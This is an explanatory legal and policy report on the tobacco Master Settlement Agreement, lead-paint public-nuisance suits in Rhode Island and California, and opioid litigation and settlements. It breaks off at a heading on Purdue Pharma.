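Minnesota settled for $6.6 billion in May 1998, before the jury reached a verdict. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had already settled, and their agreements entitled them to more money if a later state got better terms. Minnesota's lawyers had copied only 1% or 2% of the pages for use at trial, and other states used this selection in their own cases. The settlement kept the rest open to the public. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, called the work "one of the most significant public health achievements" of the late twentieth century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles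 Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*.

### The deal that failed in Congress

Humphrey had gone to trial after rejecting a national settlement that other attorneys general reached with the companies in June 1997. That deal needed an act of Congress, in part because the companies wanted limits on future lawsuits, which only a statute could give them. Senator John McCain turned the deal into a bill in April 1998, but it failed.

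The proposed settlement would have gone much further than the one that replaced it. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, it would have set aside $2.5 billion a year for tobacco control, given the FDA broad powers over how companies made and sold cigarettes, and tightened marketing limits. The companies would also have paid up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. This penalty depended on youth smoking rates, so a company could not have avoided it simply by taking down billboards. Without Congress, the attorneys general could get only the terms the companies would agree to.

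### What the Master Settlement Agreement requires

On November 23, 1998, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and four territories. The companies denied any wrongdoing. The states gave up their past and future claims for the cost of smoking-related illness, but smokers, unions and private insurers could still sue.

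The payments have no end date, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Summary of Key Points in the Master Settlement Agreement* puts them at more than $206 billion over the first 25 years. The yearly base amount rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018 onward. Each company pays according to its share of the market, and the total rises with inflation and falls when the companies ship fewer cigarettes. After these and other adjustments, the companies paid about $7.2 billion in 2018. They also agreed to put $250 million over ten years into a foundation against youth smoking, now called the Truth Initiative, and $1.45 billion over five years into public education.

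The other terms restrict what the companies do, and most have an exception.

| Subject | What the companies accepted | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No billboards, transit ads, cartoons, branded clothing or paid placement in films | Advertise in magazines and shops, and use human figures such as the Marlboro cowboy |
| Sponsorship | One brand-name sponsorship a year and no team sports | Sponsor events in the company's own name |
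| Lobbying | No opposition to certain state and local measures against youth smoking | Oppose cigarette taxes |
| Industry bodies | Closure of the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research | Form new trade associations, which states may inspect |
| Documents | A public, searchable website of papers from smoking lawsuits, for ten years | Withhold legally privileged papers and trade secrets |

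The settlement's full text, reproduced in the Idaho Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* (2018), includes Joe Camel as an example of a banned cartoon. The states have enforced the limits in court. California sued R.J. Reynolds over advertising that reached young people, and a judge ordered the company to take reasonable measures to reduce their exposure to it.

The signatories worried most that they would have to raise prices to pay the states, and that companies that had not signed could then undercut them. The agreement therefore cuts the states' payments if the signatories lose market share. The first two percentage points lost from their combined 1997 share don't count. Each further point, up to 16⅔, cuts payments by 3%. If their share fell from 99% to 92%, for example, five points would count, and payments would fall by 15%, or $1.2 billion out of $8 billion. The reduction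 applies only if economic consultants find that the agreement was a significant cause of the loss, and only if the signatories are shipping no more cigarettes than in 1997.

A state can avoid the reduction by passing and diligently enforcing a law that removes the outsiders' cost advantage. The usual version requires companies outside the agreement to pay into a reserve fund each year. The other states then absorb that state's share of the reduction. If states entitled to 90% of the money had such laws in the example above, the whole $1.2 billion would fall on the remaining states, which would receive nothing because their payments total only $800 million. A state would therefore have been reckless not to pass the law. Dozens of smaller manufacturers later joined the agreement, and more than 50 were taking part by October 2018.

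### Why the antitrust challenges failed

Wholesalers, smokers and small manufacturers argued that these clauses amounted to a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade. The Cato Institute's *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris*, a brief supporting one of the challenges, called the settlement a massive conspiracy to restrain trade.

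The defendants had two possible defenses. State-action immunity protects conduct that a state has clearly chosen to regulate in place of competition and that it actively supervises. The other defense protects people who ask the government for something, even if they ask together and the result would hurt competition. In *Bedell* (2001), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, rejected state-action immunity because no state was supervising what the companies did after the settlement. It accepted the other defense, treating the settlement as a form of petitioning the government, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

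In *Mariana v. Fisher* (2003), the same court agreed with smokers that the settlement, as they described it, created an output cartel that "on its face violates the Sherman Act". The smokers still lost, because the petitioning defense protected the state officials they had sued. In *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010), the Second Circuit rejected a challenge on different grounds. Cigarette importers had argued that New York's reserve-fund law forced them into the settlement. The court held that the law was the state's own act and did not authorize private companies to restrain trade, and that state-action immunity would protect it in any case. The Fifth Circuit (2010) rejected a broader challenge to Louisiana's law, including a claim that the states had made a compact without the consent of Congress.

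None of these rulings found that the agreement was good for competition. The companies and officials won because governments had negotiated the deal and passed the supporting laws. Competitors who privately agreed to sell less would have neither defense, which matters for the antitrust suit that chatbot subscribers filed in 2026 over an alleged AI slowdown.

### Prices and smoking

Viscusi and Hersch call the settlement a tax, and economically it works like one. The companies' payments grow with current sales, so they add to the cost of each pack, and the companies pass that cost on to buyers. A fine for past conduct would have cost a company the same amount however many cigarettes it later sold.

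In Minnesota, the average price of a pack of cigarettes rose by $0.76 in 1999, the year after the state's settlement, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*, a study of the years 1998 to 2017. Federal taxes later rose by $0.77 a pack and state taxes by $3.10. The settlement accounted for about 16% of the combined $4.63 increase.

Estimates of how smokers respond to price vary. *The Consequences of High Cigarette Excise Taxes for Low-Income Smokers* cites the standard finding that a 10% price increase reduces cigarette consumption among adults by 3% to 5%, about half of it because people quit. If a pack cost $2.20 before the increase, an extra $0.76 would raise the price by about 35%, which implies a 10% to 17% fall in consumption and 5% to 9% fewer smokers. A more recent estimate cited in the same paper implies only 2% fewer adult smokers,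 but 9% fewer among people aged 18 to 24.

These are predictions based on other price changes. Measuring the settlement's own effect is difficult because the price rose in every state at about the same time, leaving no comparable group of states without the increase. *Changes in smoking prevalence among U.S. adults by state and region* compares the change in each state's smoking rate between 1998–99 and 2006–07 with the change in its cigarette prices. This method can detect the effects of differences in state taxes, but it largely misses the effect of a price increase common to all states. The Minnesota study is a simulation that treats the settlement as a tax and applies published estimates of smokers' responses, so it assumes the settlement's effect instead of measuring it.

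About one adult in four smoked in the mid-1990s, and 15% did in 2015, according to *Impact of cigarette taxes on smoking prevalence from 2001-2015*. Youth smoking rose from 28% in 1991 to 35% in 1995, before the settlement, but federal surveys in the 2020s have found that only a few percent of high school students smoke cigarettes. Daynard, quoted in the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*, credits the settlement with "a dramatic drop in cigarette consumption, particularly with kids". The reversal among teenagers fits that view, since they have less money and respond more to price. But adult smoking was already falling before 1998, and taxes, smoke-free workplaces and the new foundation's advertising came in the same years. The settlement paid for that advertising, so part of its effect came from the advertising as well as from prices.

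### Who paid, and what the states did with the money

Smoking is most common among people with low incomes, so the price increase takes the most from those who can least afford it. Defenders answer that higher prices help people quit, and several studies find that poorer smokers respond more strongly than others, though other studies find no difference. Either way, people who keep smoking pay for the industry's deception of them through higher prices.

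The arrangement would be easier to defend if the states had spent the money on helping smokers. The agreement does not require them to, and state legislatures mostly used the money to fill budget gaps and fund tax credits and general programs. The Public Health Law Center says less than 1% of the $126 billion paid by 2018 was earmarked for tobacco prevention, but also that the yearly share fell from about 6% in 2001 to 1.9% in 2015. These figures cannot be measuring the same thing, but both are small. In 2017, the average state received more than twice what federal health officials recommended spending on tobacco control and spent about a quarter of the recommended amount. Seventeen states spent none of their settlement money on it.

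The payments also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales. By 2010, eighteen states had sold bonds backed by future payments, and total borrowing against the settlement had reached $40 billion. When smoking fell faster than the financial industry had expected, payments were lower than forecast and rating agencies downgraded many of the bonds. A state that relies on the payments loses money each time a smoker quits or switches to a brand whose maker hasn't joined the settlement, although it may also save on medical care. Quinn (2017) quotes the scholars Jacobson and Soliman, who acknowledge the settlement's shortcomings but say the public health gains would not have happened without the states' lawsuits.

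### Smokers' suits after the documents

The documents helped individual smokers too. Douglas and colleagues found that, after decades of losses, plaintiffs won 31 (41%) of the 75 cases that reached a verdict between 1995 and 2005. Only seven plaintiffs had received money by then, $115 million in all. One of the first two to be paid was a man with mesothelioma who had smoked Kent cigarettes with asbestos filters. He had the kind of signature disease that had made asbestos suits winnable. The other, Grady Carter, had lung cancer and relied on the new evidence about nicotine. A jury awarded him $750,000 in 1996, and Brown & Williamson paid in 2001.

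A Florida jury awarded a class of sick smokers $145 billion in punitive damages. The state's supreme court threw out the award in 2006 but kept the jury's findings that the companies had been negligent and that cigarettes were addictive and caused a list of diseases. Each smoker could then sue separately without proving those points again. About 8,000 did, and plaintiffs won 71 of the first 105 trials. The ruling spread the cost of proof, which had defeated the Cipollones, across thousands of plaintiffs.

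### The racketeering judgment and the 2009 Act

The federal government sued in 1999, after a four-year criminal investigation that produced one misdemeanor conviction, of a contractor. The Justice Department relied on the civil part of the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote with organized crime in mind. It wanted the companies to repay medical costs and give up their profits from fraud. The trial court dismissed the claim for medical costs in 2000, and in 2005 appellate courts ruled that the Act did not allow the claim for profits.

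Judge Gladys Kessler therefore could not award a large sum when she ruled in August 2006, after a nine-month trial. In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, she found that the companies had lied about the health effects of smoking, suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted. She also found that they were still misleading consumers, eight years after promising the states not to misrepresent the risks. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", ordered the companies to publish corrections, and extended their duty to make internal documents public. The companies appealed, and the case ended in 2010 with most of the judgment intact.

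The judgment restricted what the companies could say more than the 1998 agreement had, but it did not affect their right to sell cigarettes. Congress eventually passed the regulation promised in the 1997 deal. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA authority over how companies make and market cigarettes, using language from McCain's failed bill. Because that bill had come out of the lawsuits, the Act is good evidence that litigation can lead to legislation, though it passed eleven years after the bill failed. The Act forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or to require companies to remove all the nicotine.

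## Lead paint: a public-nuisance claim decades after the ban

The asbestos and tobacco suits began while companies were still selling those products, but lead paint had left the market before the main government lawsuits over it started in 1999 and 2000. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, had banned house paint containing more than 0.06% lead in 1978. With no sales left to stop, the plaintiffs asked the former makers to pay for cleaning up the paint still on people's walls.

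Old lead paint flakes and turns to dust, especially where windows and doors rub. Young children swallow the dust, which permanently damages their brains. In *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company et al* (2017), the California Court of Appeal traced American reports of the danger to 1895, when a San Francisco doctor described a child who had scratched paint off her crib. In 1910 Congress considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on products containing white lead, the usual pigment. A lawyer for nearly all the country's paint makers objected that the label would frighten customers, and the bill failed. Sales of white lead peaked in 1922 anyway, and by 1944 painters seldom used it inside homes. The 1978 ban completed this long decline, in which the lawsuits played no part.

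### Whose paint was on the wall

A product liability plaintiff normally has to show which company made the product that caused the injury. Clarence Borel could name brands of insulation he had handled, but a family whose toddler had swallowed dust from a 1920s windowsill usually had no idea who had made the paint. The companies did not claim to be able to tell their own lead from a competitor's. The California Supreme Court had adopted a method of dividing damages by each company's share of the market, but Rhode Island's highest court rejected it in 1991.

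Public nuisance seemed to offer a way around the problem. A government could define the hazard as all the lead paint in all the buildings of a state or county, then ask whether each company had helped create it, without needing to test any particular wall. Morris Manning & Martin, a law firm that takes the defense side, describes this as an effort to "circumvent the basic requirements" of product liability.

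### Rhode Island: a verdict and its reversal

Rhode Island's attorney general sued eight former pigment makers and their trade group, the Lead Industries Association, in October 1999. The complaint had ten counts, including negligence, fraud and strict product liability, but only the nuisance claim went to trial. The first jury deadlocked after seven weeks. Before the second trial, the state permanently gave up its product and fraud claims and asked for a trial without a jury. The judge kept the jury, partly because the state still wanted damages. He also excluded all evidence about whether any particular building contained lead paint.

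The second trial lasted four months. In February 2006 the jury found that the "cumulative presence" of lead pigment in the state's buildings was a public nuisance, and that NL Industries, Sherwin-Williams and Millennium Holdings should clean it up. It was the first such verdict by an American jury against lead pigment makers. The law firm Simpson Thacher's case summary, *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008), puts the estimated cleanup cost at more than $2 billion.

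The companies never had to pay. In *State v. Lead Industries Ass'n, Inc.* (2008), the Rhode Island Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the trial judge should have dismissed the nuisance claim at the start. The court said a nuisance defendant must have interfered with a public right and controlled the source of the harm when the harm occurred. It found that the state had not alleged interference with a public right and could not show control.

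The court based its view of the public right on an example from the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law. Pollution that deprives fifty or a hundred riverside landowners of water for their land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, but it becomes one if it kills the fish in a navigable stream, because that takes away everyone's right to fish there. The justices thought that a child's right not to swallow lead at home resembled the landowners' rights, so even many serious injuries of this kind were still private harms.

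The court required control because the usual remedy for a public nuisance is abatement, and a company that sold paint in 1925 cannot go into the house and scrape the walls. Landlords can, and the legislature had already given them that duty. The justices added that Rhode Islanders could still seek orders against landlords who let lead paint decay, and said the proper suit against a manufacturer was one for product liability.

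That last suggestion had little practical value. The state had permanently given up its product claims, and the court's own 1991 decision had closed off the easiest way to sue when nobody knew whose product was involved. *How and Why the Supreme Court of Rhode Island Made the Right Decision* (Sebok, 2008) nevertheless praised the opinion as a "rich and durable argument". Sebok, a law professor, has a point about its consistency, because the court applied a traditional definition of nuisance and left changes to legislators. But the companies that had sold the pigment paid nothing under the judgment.

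### What California requires

Santa Clara County sued in March 2000, and nine other California cities and counties eventually joined it. They asked only for abatement, since California law does not let a government collect damages when it sues over a nuisance on behalf of the people. The companies therefore had no right to a jury. In 2014, after a six-week trial, Judge James Kleinberg ordered NL Industries, Sherwin-Williams and ConAgra, the successor to the West Coast paint maker Fuller, to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. The fund would pay to inspect homes, replace windows and doors coated with lead paint, and stabilize the paint elsewhere.

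The Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment in November 2017. According to *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California* (Zeman, 2017), the court departed from the appellate courts of every other jurisdiction that had considered the question. In California, a defendant's control of the hazard does not matter, and a government has to prove four things instead.

| Element | What the government must prove | What falls short |
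|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The company actually knew of the hazard | It should have known |
| Affirmative promotion | It encouraged people to use the product in the hazardous way | It made or sold the product, or failed to warn |
| Substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | The harm to the community is significant and outweighs the conduct's social value | The harm is trivial, or purely private |
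| Causation | The promotion was a substantial factor in creating the hazard | The contribution was only theoretical or infinitesimal |

The evidence of promotion was strongest against NL, which made Dutch Boy paint. Its 1929 coloring book for children showed a painter promising that his lead "can make this playroom fairly shine". In 1950, long after its own trade group had circulated reports of poisoned children, NL was still publishing a handbook that recommended white lead for interiors. The case against Sherwin-Williams was weaker and rested mainly on 1904 newspaper advertisements for "inside" use and on the company's contributions, from 1937 to 1941, to a Lead Industries Association campaign that persuaded manufacturers to put labels recommending white lead on 20 million window sashes and doors.

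Knowledge was harder to prove. Sherwin-Williams's magazine had called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" in 1900. For Fuller, the court inferred knowledge from what the industry's leaders generally knew, citing the 1910 hearing in Congress and a 1914 speech by an official of the paint makers' association. The speaker warned that lead dust in a room was very dangerous, but he also believed that painters had largely stopped using the paint that produced it on walls and ceilings. A different judge could have read that as reassurance. The appeals court asked only whether the evidence could reasonably support the trial judge's finding, so it did not have to decide which reading was better.

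The companies also argued that nobody in the early twentieth century knew how small a dose could harm a child. The court answered that it was enough for the companies to know that interior lead paint posed a serious risk to children, even if they did not know the exact dose or how the dust reached a child's mouth. This reasoning would matter for any new technology whose makers foresee a danger without knowing exactly how it would arise.

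The court held that causation did not depend on which company had made a given can of paint, because the companies were liable for promoting a use of lead paint. If a label on a door persuaded someone to use a competitor's lead paint, the companies behind the label had still helped to create the hazard. The court accepted that even "a very minor force" could be a substantial factor, and it made each company liable for the whole sum.

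Sherwin-Williams objected that it had supplied only 6,732 of the 217,784 tons of lead that California had consumed since 1894, or about 3%. The estimate covered only lead that the company had made itself. The court also noted that most lead had gone to uses other than homes, so the company's share of all lead revealed little about its share of household paint. That criticism is fair, but a rule that can make a minor contributor pay for everything is still unjust, even though the companies could sue one another over their shares.

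The appeals court told the trial court to recalculate the fund to cover only homes built before 1951. The plaintiffs had no evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, and the judges would not assume that old advertisements kept influencing painters for another thirty years.

### Would nuisance swallow product liability?

The Rhode Island justices worried that nuisance law would "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort", a phrase from an earlier case about guns. If a city could sue over any widespread harm from a product, it would no longer need to prove a defect or identify the maker. They cited the Illinois Supreme Court, which had asked whether a public right to safe roads would let governments sue brewers over drunk driving.

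The California court replied that product liability compensates people whom a product has already injured, whereas the abatement fund in this public-nuisance case paid to prevent future injuries. The fund gave no compensation to children who already had lead poisoning. Public nuisance also required that the company had promoted a use it knew to be hazardous, not just that it had made a dangerous product.

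This answers part of the objection, because nuisance would not replace ordinary injury suits. But a government can still obtain a very large sum without proving which company made the paint, which an injured child would have to prove. Most companies advertise, so the knowledge requirement must be the main limit on the claim. That requirement also creates a bad incentive, which *Borel* avoided by holding makers to an expert's knowledge. Under the California rule, a company that studies a hazard and keeps advertising faces more legal risk than one that avoids studying it, unless the hazard is so well known in the industry that a judge will infer knowledge.

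The public-right requirement does little to narrow the claim in California. The court reasoned that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity, and that the public has a right to housing that does not poison children. But homes are not shared in the way a river is, and similar reasoning could cover food or cars. Rhode Island's rule is too narrow, because it can cover pollution that closes a public beach but not paint that had poisoned at least 37,363 children in twelve years.

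The control rule is the weaker of Rhode Island's two grounds. It makes sense if abatement means the defendant must do the repairs itself, but California ordered the companies only to pay and let owners decide whether to take part. The better argument for Rhode Island's result is that its legislature had already chosen a remedy, which was to put the duty on landlords. The share of the state's young children with lead poisoning fell from 20.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2004, without money from a judgment against the makers. But that decline is weak evidence for putting the duty on landlords, because children's blood lead levels were falling across the country and the landlord law dated only from 2002.

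Courts have since divided over nuisance claims against opioid companies, and California has brought one against OpenAI, where its own broader rule applies.

### From $1.15 billion to $305 million

The California and US Supreme Courts both declined to hear the case in 2018. According to Santa Clara County's *County of Santa Clara issues statement on U.S. Supreme Court denying review*, another trial judge set the fund for pre-1951 homes at $409 million. San Mateo County Health said the governments would have had four years to spend it and any unused money would go back to the companies. The companies therefore stood to gain from delays and low participation by homeowners. *Paint companies consider suing property owners for taking money*, a report by the San Francisco radio station KALW, described local officials' fears that the companies would obstruct the program.

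The companies had also tried to change California law through a ballot initiative but withdrew it, according to the Associated Press' *Lead paint suppliers to pay $305 million to settle California lawsuit* (2019).

NL's weak finances also gave it leverage, since a large judgment might bankrupt it. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *CA Cities and Counties announce settlement agreement with NL Industries*, the governments had accepted a sum that reflected what NL could pay in an earlier, separate deal, because a bankruptcy might have left them with a small fraction of what they were owed.

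In July 2019 all three companies settled for $305 million, about a quarter of the original award. They agreed to pay over six years and admitted no wrongdoing (Schneyer, 2019, Reuters). The governments accepted less money in return for more freedom in how they spent it. The judgment had barred them from using the fund on newer homes or exterior paint, according to Courthouse News.

### What the money has done

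Los Angeles County received $134 million, the largest share that any of the governments has reported. It planned to remove lead paint from 4,000 to 5,000 homes in eight years, starting with older homes in poor neighborhoods with many young children. It finished the 500th in October 2023, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *The Lead Free Homes LA Program Achieves 500 Homes Successfully Remediated* (2023), and later put the total at nearly 1,100. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that in April 2025 the county moved $3 million of the money to soil tests near the Eaton fire, after preliminary tests had found high lead levels downwind.

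Even the original target was small relative to the problem. It implied a cost of roughly $27,000 to $34,000 per home, so the whole $305 million would treat about 9,000 to 11,000 homes. The ten jurisdictions have about 1.5 million homes built before 1950, and the settlement could treat fewer than one in a hundred of them, though not all are hazardous.

Oakland has been even slower. In October 2024, the city had no plans to use its share before mid-2025, except to pay a consultant, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. It had already lost track of an earlier payment. KTVU's *Oakland received millions to clean up its lead* found that the city received a $539,000 check in June 2011 and did not add the money to its budget for almost a decade.

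## Opioids: large settlements and a divided law of public nuisance

Opioids are painkillers, such as oxycodone and hydrocodone, that can cause addiction and, in an overdose, stop a person's breathing. American doctors began prescribing far more of them in the 1990s, when drug makers promoted them as safe for long-term pain. State and local governments later sued the makers, the wholesale distributors and the pharmacies over the cost of the addiction that followed. Like the lead paint plaintiffs, they relied mainly on public nuisance. Several states' highest courts have rejected that theory, yet the companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion.

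### Thousands of suits before one judge

West Virginia sued opioid distributors in 2012, but most governments waited until 2017 or later. In December 2017 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the opioid suits to Dan Polster, a judge in Cleveland, Ohio. Cities, counties and Native American tribes brought most of the cases before him, while states usually sued in their own courts. By October 2025 governments had filed more than 4,000 suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025).

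Polster told the lawyers at an early hearing that he wanted to avoid years of trials and reach a settlement that would reduce the number of pills. He scheduled bellwether trials anyway, which gave both sides a deadline. In October 2019, hours before the first trial was due to open, the three largest distributors and the drug maker Teva settled with two Ohio counties for $260 million.

Unlike the lead paint plaintiffs, who could not tell whose pigment was on a wall, the opioid plaintiffs could trace the drugs to their suppliers through ARCOS, a federal database of the shipments that makers and distributors must report to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In 2018 Polster ordered the agency to give the plaintiffs its records for 2006 to 2014, so each county could see which companies had supplied its pharmacies.

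The judge refused to let the public see the data. *The Washington Post* and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper appealed, and in June 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states, ruled that he could not keep the data secret indefinitely. The first release covered 2006 to 2012 and recorded about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills. Company papers also became public that summer, including an email in which a sales manager at the drug maker Mallinckrodt joked that the pills were like Doritos and that the company would make more.

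### Oklahoma, Ohio and Maryland

The trials have had very different results.

| Place | Defendants | Result at trial | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Johnson & Johnson | $465 million award, 2019 | State's highest court reversed it, 2021 |
| Two Ohio counties | CVS, Walgreens, Walmart | $650 million award, 2022 | Ohio's highest court ruled that state law bars such claims, 2024 |
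| Baltimore | McKesson, AmerisourceBergen | $152 million award | Maryland's highest court vacated it, 2026 |
| Huntington, West Virginia | The three largest distributors | Companies won, 2022 | Appeals court ordered a new decision, 2025; companies won again, 2026 |
| Washington State | Albertsons | $900 million award, 2026 | Albertsons can appeal |

Oklahoma sued three opioid makers in 2017. Two settled, leaving Johnson & Johnson, which had only about 3% of the market, according to *Pain-killer*, an account by the law firm Clausen Miller. After a 33-day trial without a jury, a judge ordered the company to pay $572 million for one year of the state's plan to deal with the epidemic, and later cut the sum to $465 million because of a calculation error, as Product Law Perspective (2021) reported.

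The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to one, holding that the state's nuisance statute does not cover making, marketing and selling products. Like Rhode Island's justices in the lead paint case, it also objected that the company no longer controlled the product when the harm occurred. It said the trial judge had gone "too far" by creating and funding government programs, according to NonDoc's *Johnson & Johnson opioid decision, McCurtain County election*. That last objection has some force, because one judge had set part of a state's health budget and charged all of it to a company with a very small share of sales.

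The Ohio ruling depended on the wording of a statute. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court had let Cincinnati sue gun makers for public nuisance. The legislature then amended its product liability law, apparently in response, so that a product liability claim "also includes any public nuisance claim" over a product's design, marketing or sale. The same law abolished all judge-made product liability claims. In the opioid case, the counties argued that the amendment covered only demands for compensation, whereas they wanted abatement. In *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, Justice Deters (2024) replied that "also" created a separate category of claim, for which the type of remedy did not matter. This reading removed the legal basis for a $650 million opioid award.

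Maryland's highest court held in March 2026 that selling and dispensing opioids could not be a public nuisance under judge-made law, noting that state and federal regulations already covered dispensing, according to The Baltimore Banner. A month later it vacated Baltimore's award, as Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore's $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026) reported. Maine's top court has also refused such claims. In October 2026, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed to decide whether pharmacies can be liable for harms "ranging from litter to murder", according to its order in *CVS Pharmacy, Inc. v. The City of Philadelphia* (2026).

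Plaintiffs have not always won even under California's broader test, which comes from the lead paint case. In 2021 a California judge rejected a claim by several local governments because they had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically improper prescriptions. The next year another judge in the state found Walgreens liable to San Francisco.

### Huntington

Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued the three companies that distribute about 90% of the opioids in the United States: AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson. According to Newsday, they accused the companies of shipping 81 million pills in eight years to a county with fewer than 100,000 residents. Opioid-related overdoses killed 1,002 people in the county between 2001 and 2018.

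Federal rules require distributors to identify "suspicious" orders, which are unusually large, frequent or out of pattern, and report them to the DEA. The agency said in 2007 that distributors must not ship them either. Each company had a monitoring system based on monthly limits for each pharmacy. Judge Keenan (2025) wrote in *Cabell County Commission v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* that AmerisourceBergen set its limits at three times a pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months. A pharmacy that normally ordered 10,000 pills a month could therefore order almost 30,000 without review. After four months at that level, its limit would be almost 90,000.

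The companies often raised the limits further when a pharmacy came close to them. One AmerisourceBergen employee described warning pharmacies so they could ask for an increase and avoid "a bunch of orders" reaching the DEA. Between 2007 and 2011 the company logged 775 orders above the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 as suspicious.

David Faber, the federal trial judge, heard 70 witnesses in 2021 and ruled for the companies the next year. He concluded that West Virginia's nuisance law did not apply to product sales, that the distributors only had to avoid pharmacies that were practically part of the illegal market, and that abatement could not include paying for addiction treatment. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected all three conclusions. It had asked West Virginia's highest court whether opioid distribution could be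 a public nuisance, but that court declined to answer, so the federal judges had to predict what it would say. They sent the case back to Faber to decide again under the correct standard.

In November 2026 Faber again ruled for the companies. According to *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026), he found that doctors prescribing in good faith had driven the volume of pills, and that distributors saw only pharmacies' bulk orders, not individual prescriptions. The plaintiffs plan to appeal.

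Faber's reasoning is most convincing about the total number of pills. Doctors across the country were prescribing more, and he found no evidence that the distributors caused the increase. It is weaker for the worst pharmacies. Two local doctors prescribed more than 24 million pills between them, and both eventually lost their licenses. The Fourth Circuit noted undisputed evidence that the distributors had access to data on how much the two prescribed. Still, the plaintiffs need to estimate how many pills a careful distributor would have stopped, and Faber found their expert's methods unconvincing.

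Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Huntington and Cabell County stayed out of the national settlement because they hoped to win more. They asked for $2.5 billion over 15 years and have so far won nothing from these companies.

Washington State did much better by refusing to join a national deal with Albertsons, a grocery chain that runs pharmacies. In April 2026 the chain agreed to pay up to $774 million to settle with governments elsewhere. In November a judge ordered it to pay $900 million to Washington alone. According to OPB's *Albertsons must pay $900M for role in Washington opioid crisis, judge rules* (2026), the state argued that the chain had filled more than 6.5 million prescriptions without showing that its pharmacists had checked them properly. One customer received over 5,000 pills in a month. Albertsons blamed the doctors, as the distributors had, but pharmacists see each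 prescription and can refuse to fill it.

### Why companies settled when they might have won

A victory in one state does not protect a company in another. Johnson & Johnson agreed to its national settlement in July 2021, four months before it won in Oklahoma, and kept to it afterwards. The Oklahoma award had covered a single year and was about $116 for each of the state's 4 million residents. At that rate, one year for the whole country would have cost about $38 billion, compared with the settlement of up to $5 billion.

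The distributors also settled cases they had good prospects of winning. Soon after Faber's first ruling in their favor, they agreed to pay $400 million to other communities in West Virginia (Douglas, *Appeals Court Sends Cabell/Huntington Opioid Case Back To Judge*).

Settlements also let companies spread out their payments. The distributors promised up to $21 billion over 18 years. If they paid in equal yearly amounts and earned 10% a year on the unpaid money, about $9.6 billion set aside at the start would cover the full $21 billion.

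In return, the companies wanted to end as many claims as possible, so they made the deals depend on wide participation. Washington State's own agreement with the distributors required every local government that had sued, and at least 90% of the larger ones that had not, to accept it, according to the Washington Attorney General. In the national deals, states also lost money if too few of their cities and counties signed. This put pressure on local governments to join, even if they thought their own claims were worth more.

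Grouping cases can itself push a company to settle. Pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers and employers, complained that Judge Polster was forcing them to "settle for enormous sums or litigate for years hundreds of cases", according to Law360's *PBMs Hammer Opioid Judge In Last-Ditch Gambit At 6th Circ*. Law360's *6th Circ. Blocks 100s Of Opioid MDL Cases Targeting PBMs* reported that the Sixth Circuit agreed he had "clearly abused" his authority by letting hundreds of governments add claims against them at once.

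A lawyer for the two counties told reporters that the Ohio ruling undermined "the very legal basis" of settlements worth nearly $60 billion, according to ABA Journal's *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*. The companies had signed most of those deals while the law was unsettled. The rulings have probably reduced what later plaintiffs can demand, though Albertsons agreed to its national deal only a month after the Maryland decision.

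### The money

The main agreements add up to about $56 billion, if every company pays the maximum.

| Companies | Maximum payment | When they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health, McKesson | $21 billion | 2021 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5 billion | 2021 |
| Teva and Allergan, drug makers | $6.6 billion | 2022 |
| CVS, Walgreens, Walmart | $13.8 billion | 2022 |
| Kroger | $1.4 billion | 2023 |
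| Albertsons | $0.8 billion | 2026 |
| Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family | $7.4 billion | 2025 |

Tribes made separate agreements, including one for about $590 million with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson. Smaller deals continue, and in July 2026 seven more drug makers settled with Maryland for $13 million (Hayward 2026, *Seven drug companies to pay Maryland $13M in opioid settlement*).

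Companies do not always pay the full amount they promise. Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $1.7 billion in its first bankruptcy, then went bankrupt again in 2023 and cut about $1 billion from what it still owed.

### Purdue and the Sacklers

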